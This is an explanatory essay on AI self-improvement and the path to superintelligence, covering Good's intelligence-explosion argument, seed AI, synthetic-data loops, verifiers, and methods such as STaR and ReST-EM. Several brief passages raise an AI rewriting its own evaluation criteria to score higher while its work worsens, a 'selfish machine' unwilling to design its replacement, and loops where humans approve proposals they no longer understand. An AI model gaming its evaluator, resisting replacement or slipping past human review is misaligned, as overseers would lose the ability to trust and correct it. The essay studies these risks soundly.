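# AI self-improvement as a route to superintelligence

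## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

AI self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". It stayed theoretical for half a century. Several startups, including Recursive and Mirendil, now pursue it as their main business, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that the largest AI companies are starting to pursue it too. Many researchers think it could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. People use the term "self-improvement" loosely, for anything from a chatbot correcting its own essay to a laboratory that runs without human staff.

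### How a language model is made

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network made up of many layers of simple processing units, with connections of varying strength between them. The strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. A training algorithm sets the weights by showing the network an example, measuring how wrong its response was, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating. For a model, learning means a change in its weights. A training run is this process carried out from start to finish on a large cluster of computers.

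The first and biggest stage is pretraining. The network reads an enormous body of text and predicts what comes next at each point. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

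Developers then train the base model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Some of these examples may be synthetic data, meaning a model wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can reflect the preferences of human raters or, in mathematics and programming, come from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning is already partly self-improvement, because the model writes the material it learns from and only the problems and scores come from outside. Many models also learn this way to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer.

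A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. By itself, a model takes in text and returns text, which is not enough to fix a bug in a large program. For that it needs a harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that let it open files, run the program, read the error message and try again. A model working in such a harness is an agent.

### What improves, and what does the improving

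In the loosest sense, all machine learning is self-improvement. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) classifies self-improvement by which parts of a system can change, starting with ordinary training, where the weights change while people keep the data, objective, architecture and code fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must participate in producing the better version and some evaluator must define "better".

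An evaluator is anything that measures the quality of a candidate. Without one, nobody could tell whether a system's changes to itself are improvements. A verifier is an evaluator that can confirm an answer with high reliability, as a proof checker does for a mathematical proof. Program tests are less reliable, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. A judge is a model that scores answers, and it can make mistakes or be gamed.

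The smallest thing a system can improve is a single output. It writes an answer, criticises it and writes another, but the system itself is unchanged when the conversation ends. A lasting improvement has to be stored somewhere. It can change the weights, through training data that the model wrote or selected. It can change the harness, by adding a tool or rewriting a prompt, or the evaluator, by making a judge more accurate. It can also change the research process, when AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and find better algorithms, in which case the system that benefits may not be the one that did the work.

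Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put these processes into one update rule:

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here k is the version number. X is the target, the thing being changed, which may be an output, the model, the harness, the improver itself or the environment (the tasks and conditions the agent works in). Φ (phi) is the feedback available at that version, such as test results or a person's comments. 𝓘 is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Under this rule, the improver takes version k of the target and the feedback on it, and produces version k+1.

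Suppose the target is the prompt that tells an agent how to fix bugs, now in its third version. The feedback is a record of the bugs the agent failed to fix. The improver is a program that shows this record to a model, collects five rewritten prompts, tests each on a set of known bugs and keeps the best as version four.

In this example the prompt gets better and the procedure for rewriting it stays the same. Run it a hundred times and it is still the same procedure. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the improver gets better too, so that each round leaves the system more able to carry out the next one. In the notation, the improver takes the place of the target:

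$$\mathcal{I}^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(\mathcal{I}^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

The equation shows only that the improver has changed, not that it has become better at improving systems. A run of ever stronger agents doesn't show this either, just as a coach can turn out better players every year without becoming a better coach. One way to test it is to start the old and new improvers from the same system, give them equal budgets and compare the gains. Liu and colleagues report two such comparisons. In MetaRSI-v1, the updated improver added 7.2 points in the second round, while the old one added 4.9. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The gain per round shrank for both, and the resources used to update the improver were counted separately. The other comparison tested a research agent discovered by AIDE² against AIDE²'s original improver. After three runs of 50 steps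 each, the two finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, which is no evidence that either was better. So an improver can get measurably better, at least in one setting, even while progress slows down.

### Who sets the standard, and who approves the change

Some self-improvement loops have a fixed target. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which its Claude model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The evaluator is outside the system and does not change. Chen and colleagues call this kind of work bounded, because it converges and anyone can measure its progress. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the evaluator or the process of improvement, so it has no fixed outside standard and need not converge. A system that rewrites its own evaluation criteria can score higher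 while its work gets worse.

Open-endedness and recursion often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An agent could rewrite its own improver while people keep grading it with the same outside test, which would be recursive but bounded. It could also relax its own grading standard without getting better at anything, including improving itself, which would be open-ended but not recursive.

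Self-improvement loops also differ in who or what approves changes. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic signal accepts or rejects changes, and people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the work they surveyed is of the second type. Their finding describes published research, and they point out that outsiders can see only what the leading companies publish about their internal work.

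These categories are less distinct than they look. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The members soon found that they had to settle what counted as recursive self-improvement. They had to consider cases where people still perform some of the steps, and cases where the AI does everything except that people supply hardware or approve each proposal. Conitzer worries that people who approve the proposals may stop understanding them, and continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and who may seldom overrule it. A loop that formally includes a person can therefore be closed, or nearly so.

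### Five cases

A model that drafts an essay, criticises the draft and revises it improves itself only in the weakest sense, because only the output changes. Liu and colleagues would not count this as a lasting improvement of the agent. Whether the output has improved also depends on who evaluates it. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology and did much less for faithfulness to the original. A reader who cares about style would say the model had improved its work, but someone checking the translation against the source might not.

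When a model trains on its own filtered answers, the gain stays in the weights. The model answers many questions, a filter keeps the answers that pass a check, and training on those produces the next version. People wrote the sampling method, the filter and the training algorithm, and none of these changes from round to round. But the model proposes the answers, and a better model may propose better training data. It seems fair to call this process partly recursive, provided that someone shows later rounds benefit from the improved model. If the filter is a fixed check against known answers, there is also a limit to how far the process can improve the model.

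An agent that edits its own tools changes its harness but not its weights. Chen and colleagues regard this as the most concrete form of a system rewriting itself, since the harness is ordinary text and code that anyone, including the agent, can read. Whether the improvement is recursive depends on which tools the agent edits. A better tool for editing and testing code helps with the next round of edits, while a better calculator helps only with sums. The agent benefits from a new tool only if its model uses it, and Liu and colleagues caution that a bigger toolset does not by itself mean better use of tools.

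In 2026, the everyday case is engineers using AI to write the code that trains the next model. At Anthropic, where Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026, engineers direct and review the work, and people still choose most of the goals. This work improves the research process and a later Claude, not the Claude that writes the code. Under the broad definition, this is self-improvement because the system helps produce its own next version. Weston and Foerster, however, reserve "self-improvement" for AI that improves without people. They recommend "co-improvement", their term for collaboration in which researchers and AI each make the other more capable.

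The last case is a model that designs its successor. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says it does not yet have one. Others object that a system that builds a successor is not improving itself. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls it the "easy" kind when AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, and the "hard" kind when an AI restructures itself while keeping its memories and goals. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, counts only direct self-modification as the true form. The dispute is partly about words, but the distinction also matters for whether an AI's goals are preserved. An AI that modifies itself and understands how its own preferences are stored might be able to preserve them. An AI that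 trains a new model faces the problem human developers face now, of getting the new model to have the intended goals, and Lermen expects each generation might drift further from the original ones.

An AI system can build another AI without building a successor. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many. The new model was far weaker than the one that made it, as expected with so little computing power. The steps ran without human help, but the result does not meet the definition because the new model was not better. Even a successor that surpassed its maker would have to be better at designing AI, not just at answering questions, for the process to count as recursive.

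### Where the self ends

All five cases assume that we can tell what is part of the system and what is not. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is and argues that how we draw a system's boundaries affects what we can understand about its abilities. He writes that something has to generate the signal that drives improvement, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. He doubts that current models can do both well. His evidence is a summer 2026 experiment in which agents received the research questions of unpublished human papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed to take feedback or to abandon approaches that were plainly not working.

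Whether an AI system is improving itself depends on what counts as the "self." At an AI company, staff may use existing models to build new ones and learn from those models, while revenue pays for more chips. If the "self" is one set of weights, very little self-improvement is happening, because those weights stay frozen and a different set replaces them. If it is the whole company, self-improvement is happening, but it began before the models could write code, as it does in any firm that invests in its own tools and training. Both definitions are valid, but problems arise when an argument switches between them and treats the speed of the whole company as evidence of what its models could do without the staff. That inference needs a separate account of which problems the staff choose, which results they reject, and whether the models would keep improving if the staff stopped contributing.

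## Why do researchers expect self-improvement to lead beyond human ability?

The first people to predict that machines would improve past human level pictured one machine designing the next. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, wrote that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes that line in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, but credits the specific mechanism to I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1959 report excerpted in Stafforini's *Irving John Good*, Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, he wrote, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines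 handled the problem.

### Good's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good adds that people seldom make this point outside science fiction (full passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

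A machine that is better than people at everything is, by definition, better than people at designing machines. Good did not prove that people can build the first such machine, or that each generation of machines will be able to improve on the last by a worthwhile amount.

Good (1962) had sketched an answer to the first problem three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good also distinguished a machine building a successor from a machine modifying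 itself. He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but that people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger.

He guessed 1978 in 1962, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Both predictions were wrong. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave machines useful for translation and looking things up but uninspired compared with gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but didn't argue why.

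The second gap has drawn more criticism. J. Storrs Hall grants, for the sake of argument, that people will one day build an AI equal to a human, and that this AI could then build another equal to itself. Hall argues that neither the people nor the AI could necessarily go on improving without limit, because being able to build an equal does not mean being able to build something better. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, object that improvement in a technology has usually sped up for a while and then leveled off, following an S-shaped curve.

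Yampolskiy (2015), a survey of self-improving software, discusses a threshold of complexity proposed by the mathematician John von Neumann. Below the threshold, machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, while above it they can build machines that are as complex or more so. If intelligence works this way, the failure of every simple program to achieve runaway self-improvement is little evidence of what a more complex one would do. But nobody knows whether intelligence has such a threshold, or where it would lie.

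Researchers have long disagreed about the intelligence explosion argument. A 2017 survey asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. About 29% called it likely or quite likely, 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

### Seed AI

Good's machine is already superhuman when the intelligence explosion begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what would happen if self-improvement started well before a machine reached that level. He used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

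Yudkowsky bases his case on a comparison with evolution. Evolution designed the human brain without foresight. It could keep only changes that helped immediately, and it could never reorganise the whole design, as a programmer can with a messy program. People cannot rewrite their own neurons either. A seed AI would have neither limitation, because its designers are intelligent, it can read its own code, and it can apply whatever intelligence it already has to the next round of design.

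Yudkowsky saw that self-improvement poses a chicken-and-egg problem, because an AI too weak to understand complex designs cannot do much to improve its own. He expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple, clear performance measures supplied by programmers. This describes much of today's practice fairly well. He expected the process to speed up sharply past some point. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) considers a takeoff to superintelligence in "weeks or hours". It treats an extremely rapid takeoff as both the assumption a careful designer should make and the most likely outcome.

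*Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes the idea more narrowly, as an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. That picture suited the AI of the time, when intelligence seemed to be something programmers would write down. Some programs did modify parts of themselves, such as Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which altered its own rules of thumb, but none had the general intelligence that the argument needs.

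### From rewriting code to making data

Large language models changed where to look for self-improvement. Their abilities lie in billions of weights, and the code that runs them contains almost nothing about chemistry or grammar. An AI that read this code would learn little about why it succeeds at one task and fails at another. Rewriting the code can make training more efficient or effective, but the direct way to change what a model can do is to change what it trains on. Good partly anticipated this. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and in 1962 he had compared training a brain-like machine to training a baby. People would first give it demonstrations with positive and negative reinforcement, then talk with it, again with reinforcement. But he still expected the intelligence explosion to come from machines designing other machines.

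In *Seed AI milestones*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky called learning "weak" self-improvement because an outside process does the improving and does not itself get stronger. In "strong" self-improvement, that process gets stronger too. A model that learns from human text is clearly a weak case, but one that writes its own training text is harder to classify, because the source of the data improves while the training algorithm stays the same.

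Within a year, several people argued publicly that this second kind of learning could take models past human level. In July 2024, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project, code-named Strawberry, that resembled STaR, a Stanford method in which a language model learns from its own successful reasoning. Noah Goodman, one of the method's creators, told Reuters that models could use it to improve themselves by repeatedly creating their own training data. He said this could in theory take them beyond human-level intelligence, which he called "both exciting and terrifying".

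That September OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The forum post *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* described how developers were using both human-labelled and synthetic data to refine their models after pretraining. Human labels improved quality but were slow to collect, whereas synthetic data was easy to scale up. The post concluded that human-labelled data might become mostly unnecessary as models became reliable enough to judge text.

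In a January 2025 forum comment quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 is "to generate training data for the next model". If o1 reaches the right answer after several dead ends, its developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version, so that the next model reaches the answer more directly. If this works, a company might do better to use its best model to generate training data than to sell access to it. Branwen was trying to explain why OpenAI's staff had become so optimistic, but did not fully share their optimism. Until the new skills carried over to distant subjects, the method might only raise test scores once and then stop helping.

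In April 2025 David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI was close to learning all it could from human data in mathematics, programming and science, and that future agents would learn mostly from experience, by acting in an environment over long periods and observing the results. Their example was DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs in a formal language and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton expect new knowledge to come from outside the model, through the responses of proof checkers, experiments and users, rather than from the model reading its own writing.

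### The modern argument

These statements differ in emphasis, but they fit into one argument with five premises:

1. The stock of useful human text is finite, and developers are approaching the end of it.
2. Imitating people gives a model no direct way to surpass them.
3. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one.
4. Developers can therefore turn computing power into new training data, by having a model make many attempts and keeping the ones that pass a check.
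5. A model trained on this data is better, and so makes better data for the next round.

If all five claims hold, repeated rounds of self-improvement could take a model beyond the abilities of the people whose writing it was first trained on. The first two claims are reasons to want another source of data, and the other three describe a source that might keep growing.

### How much human text is left

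The standard estimate of the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It comes from the research group Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). A token is a short piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word, so 300 trillion tokens is about 240 trillion words. The estimate excludes poor-quality text and allows for a model training on the same text several times. The paper also gives an 80% chance that, if 2024 trends continued, developers would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

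Text is running short because demand for it is growing much faster than supply. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, and developers get the most from a given amount of computation by increasing both together. Fourfold growth in computation therefore calls for about twice as much text each year.

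Forecasts of when text will run out have changed before, though. In 2022 the same group expected developers to exhaust high-quality text by 2024, but two years later it revised the date to about 2028. One reason was that carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as good as books and scientific papers for training, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. The other was that training a model on the same text more than once still helps. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text, after which the benefit fades quickly.

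Better training methods could make the supply of human text last longer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited training data to 200 million tokens but allowed unlimited computation. It estimated that its best recipe needed about a fifth of the data that a standard recipe needed for the same result. Part of the improvement came from a much stronger penalty on large weights, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. The experiment used less than a millionth of the estimated stock of human text, so it is uncertain how much of the reduction would remain at full scale.

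The shortage of text is real, but it would not stop progress abruptly. Developers could also enlarge their models while holding the text fixed. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before they level off. Scarcity gives companies a strong motive to try model-made data, but it doesn't show that such data works. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming.

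### Why imitation may not be enough

A perfectly pretrained model would write just as people write, including their mistakes. If most people get a question wrong, the best prediction of what they will write is the wrong answer. As Silver and Sutton also point out, a model cannot copy a theorem that nobody has proved yet. But a program can learn without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a famous case from reinforcement learning, learned Go without any human games and beat the earlier versions that had started from them.

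A model trained to imitate human writing can still exceed the individual writers in some ways. Its training text includes work by specialists in every field, which no person has time to read. Where people make different mistakes, a model that combines their answers can be more accurate than most of them, just as the average of a crowd's guesses can be closer than a typical member's guess. Text also contains information that its authors did not work out. For example, a clerk can copy a table of boiling points without knowing any chemistry, but a model that predicts the missing entries well has learned something about chemistry.

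For these reasons, the premise is only that there is no *direct* way to exceed human ability. A good imitator could know more than any single person and still not know more than the best specialist in each field. Superintelligence, as defined earlier, requires knowing more than those specialists.

### Checking and producing

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute. Similarly, a formal proof may take years to find, but a proof checker can confirm it step by step. Researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for how much better a system is at recognising good answers than at producing them. Where the gap is wide, a model can make many attempts at a problem and recognise good answers that it would rarely produce on a single attempt.

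The results of many valuable tasks are slow or difficult to check. A model might propose hundreds of cell biology experiments in a day, but a laboratory might need months to test each one. Nobody can look up what would have happened to an economy under a different interest rate. Even in mathematics, checking only the final number lets through answers reached by bad reasoning. Another model can judge the work, but it has its own blind spots, and the new information then comes from its judgment rather than from real-world results.

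Small error rates in the check matter more than one might expect. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, and *f* the chance that the check accepts a wrong attempt. If the check accepts every right attempt, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose the model is right 2% of the time. A perfect check would accept only correct answers. If the check lets through 5% of the wrong answers, only 29% of the accepted answers, which become the new training data, are correct. The problem gets worse as questions get harder, because the model is right less often. The same check can therefore be good enough for school mathematics but fail on research problems. This makes the premise much stronger where a verifier exists than where developers have to rely on a judge.

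### Turning computing power into data

With a reliable check, the arithmetic favours persistence. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. If one succeeds, the developer can add the solution to the training data, and the next model may need only a few attempts, or one. Branwen cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's observation that even a short search can make a model perform as well as one that is hundreds or thousands of times larger. In that sense, training on the results of a search is like training on the work of a much better model that does not exist yet.

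Researchers can also use computing power to add to existing text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compares two models with 8 billion weights each. Both had the same 10 billion tokens of documents and a limit of 40 billion training tokens. One model trained on the documents four times, while the other trained on them once, with model-written reasoning added to the text. They performed similarly at first, but then the model that repeated the documents levelled off or slowed while the other kept improving, most clearly in mathematics.

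This supports the premise, but it doesn't show a model improving itself. The researchers trained both models from scratch, so the added reasoning had to come from another, already trained model. Some of the gain may be knowledge passed on from that model rather than extra learning from the documents.

Repeated attempts also have limits. Attempts by one model are not really independent, and a model that takes a wrong approach to a problem may make the same mistake a hundred times. When *p* is one in a billion, a hundred attempts will almost certainly all fail. Branwen likened search to a stimulant because it raises scores at once but soon stops helping, after which further gains require a smarter model. Pretraining on model-written text has a different weakness. *RePro* (2025), which describes a method for rewriting web pages as training text, warns that such data can lack variety and drift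 away from real text. Checking for correctness does not fix the lack of variety, since a million correct solutions can all use the same method.

### Whether a better model makes better data

The earlier premises allow for a single improvement, and the last premise is that one improvement can lead to another. Consider a set of problems that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts. A hundred attempts at one of them have about a 1% chance of solving it at least once, so the set yields almost no training data. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to one in a hundred, that chance rises to 63%. The hundred attempts take no more computing than before, but the set now yields enough solutions to train on, and these can prepare the model for still harder problems.

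That works only if practice on easier problems raises the success rate on harder ones. A model that only gets faster at what it could already do will supply cleaner data about the same things. The loop also needs a supply of harder problems and a check that still works on them. Hall's objection applies here in a new form, since a model could make data good enough to reproduce its own ability but not good enough to exceed it. Even Yudkowsky, who expected a rapid takeoff, warned that we can learn little from the record of weak self-improvement about the speed of a system that drives its own development, which might be slower than exponential early on and faster later. In the MetaRSI-v1 comparison described earlier, a better improver brought larger gains than the old one, but the gains still shrank from round to round.

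An AI that is better than people at problems whose answers can be checked would still have to become better than them at virtually everything else, which could happen in two ways. Skills learned in mathematics and programming might carry over to law, management or biology, which Branwen was waiting to see in January 2025. Or developers might build good enough checks for those fields one at a time, in which case progress would be uneven and its speed would depend on how fast experiments can be run.

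Some researchers think AI research itself offers a shortcut, because its results are partly checkable. A computer can usually measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error for a given amount of compute. If models become very good at AI research, they could help find methods that improve them in other fields. This connects the argument about data to Good's original argument, in which the most important activity was designing machines.

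### Who pursues it in 2026

The leading companies are now trying to automate AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms and has sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models. Anthropic studies how close it is to building a model that could develop its own successor. Sakana AI in Tokyo has a laboratory devoted to self-improvement, and startups such as Recursive and Mirendil are devoted to it entirely.

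Perrigo (2026), in the *Time* article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it. Several leaders already describe the result as the "singularity", the older theorists' term for the point at which technological growth escapes human control. Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills".

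Doubters think such language also serves as marketing. In May 2026 the technology site TechCrunch ran a headline calling recursive self-improvement "the new AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the industry's previous name for its goal) and describing it as just as hard to pin down. This vagueness is useful to companies raising money, because the term can describe either a program that tunes its own prompts or a machine that designs its successor, and investors may pay for the second while getting the first. Warnings can also work as advertisements, since a product that might soon outthink its makers sounds impressive. Altman himself described the singularity as "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point, which is much milder than the explosion Good described.

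The five premises are no less plausible because companies profit from them, and Good had no commercial interest in them in 1959. But when a company announces self-improvement, its commercial interest is a good reason to ask what improved, who or what checked it, and whether the next round went better than the last.

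## How can a model learn from its own answers?

In the simplest self-improvement loop in wide use, a model trains on its own filtered answers. The model answers each question in a large set, often several times, and a check such as an answer key rejects the wrong answers. Training makes the remaining answers more likely, and the new version of the model then answers the questions again.

A model can learn from its own answers because the training loop adds an evaluation of each one, which the model may not be able to make reliably by itself.

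### STaR

The original method for language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Models answer hard questions better when they write out their reasoning first, but worked solutions are much scarcer than questions with only final answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues therefore had a model write the missing reasoning. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ten worked examples and had it reason through thousands of questions in the same style. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the original model on it, and used the trained model to write the next batch.

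A question that the model never gets right yields no training data, so this loop stalls once the model runs out of new questions it can solve. To get past that point, the researchers showed the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, which they called rationalization. One example question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. If the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, the model only has to explain why a cart makes sense. The researchers then removed the hint from the prompt and trained the model as if it had found the answer unaided.

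On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% before training. The loop raised this to 68.8%, and to 72.5% with rationalization. GPT-3, a model thirty times larger, scored 73.0% after training to give the answers directly. On grade-school word problems, STaR raised the score from 3.1% to 10.7%, and rationalization made little difference. These scores are outdated, since current models solve nearly all such problems, but the loop is still in use.

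The most informative experiment used addition. Without rationalization, the model did badly at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. With rationalization, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. A later version, trained on longer sums, also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, though it had seen none of those lengths in training. Practice on easier problems therefore raised the success rate on harder ones, as the argument for repeated rounds requires, but difficulty increases more gradually in addition than in most tasks.

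The loop also needs somewhere to start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak to begin even with addition.

### Expert iteration

STaR belongs to a family of methods called expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed it for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Their program had a fast apprentice, a neural network that proposed a move immediately, and a slow expert, which simulated 10,000 continuations before choosing a move. The apprentice trained to imitate the expert. The expert then used the apprentice's proposals to focus its search on more promising moves, which made it a stronger player for the apprentice to imitate in the next round.

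After its first round of training, the apprentice alone won 87 of 162 games against the search program it had imitated. When it guided that search, the combination won 97% of games against the unguided version. Guidance made the search about half as fast, but the extra time doesn't explain the result, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search produced a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices, still without search, comfortably beat the slow experts of earlier rounds. The finished program learned from scratch and won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move on a small board. AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, applied the same idea to Go with about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

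A model can use extra computation to find better answers than it gives at once, then train on those answers so that it can produce them without the extra computation. For a language model, the extra computation can be as simple as writing many answers and keeping the ones that pass a check. Anthony and colleagues point out that each round's gain is limited by how much better the expert (the model with extra computation) is than the apprentice (the model trained to imitate it). How much of that gain the apprentice gets depends on how well it imitates the expert. If the extra computation finds nothing better than the model's first attempt, the model stops improving.

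### What the check lets through

A model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time has a 97% chance of getting at least one right answer in sixteen independent attempts. It can therefore supply a correct solution to nearly every question of this difficulty, provided there is a way to identify which answer is correct.

The formula given earlier shows that the share of accepted answers that are correct depends heavily on how many wrong answers the check accepts. On harder questions, which the model gets right 5% of the time, only about 34% of accepted answers are correct if the check accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. If it accepts 1% of the wrong ones instead, about 84% are correct.

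The same check produces cleaner data when the model is better. When 20% of the model's answers are right, the check that passes 10% of wrong answers gives a set that is about 71% right. Later rounds can therefore have cleaner data than earlier ones, as long as the questions stay the same.

An answer key can check answers without error, but it is a poor check on the reasoning behind them. On a five-option question, one guess in five passes. If a model reasons soundly on 5% of such questions and guesses on the rest, only about 21% of the reasoning it trains on is sound. Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the reasoning that passed was circular, asserting that the answer had whatever property the question asked for. When they sampled more varied answers instead of using hints, the models got worse because more answers were right for the wrong reasons.

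### Answer keys and program tests

A year later, a Google DeepMind team reached nearly the opposite conclusion about hints and sampling. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found in early tests that hints produced many more solutions with faulty reasoning but a correct answer, so they used only sampling. The results may differ partly because the team used competition mathematics, where a lucky guess is rarely right, and programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests. Their models, from Google's PaLM 2 family, were also much stronger than GPT-J.

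In each round of a method called ReST-EM, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. The researchers checked each solution against an answer key or with program tests. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. Without this limit, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time would supply about 29 correct solutions out of 32, while one that it solves 5% of the time would supply one or two. Like STaR, ReST-EM retrained the original model in every round instead of training the latest version further.

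Accuracy rose by about six percentage points in both subjects, and the larger model gained slightly more. These scores are also historical, but three comparisons in the study still matter.

- **Human or model solutions.** The researchers took about 5,000 problems with one human-written and one model-written solution each. Training on the model's solutions worked better. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.
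- **More rounds or more data.** The larger model reached 41.0% in mathematics after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%. Having the improved model write the next batch therefore helped, but only a little. In programming, a second round made the model worse, probably because it had overfitted to the small set of problems.
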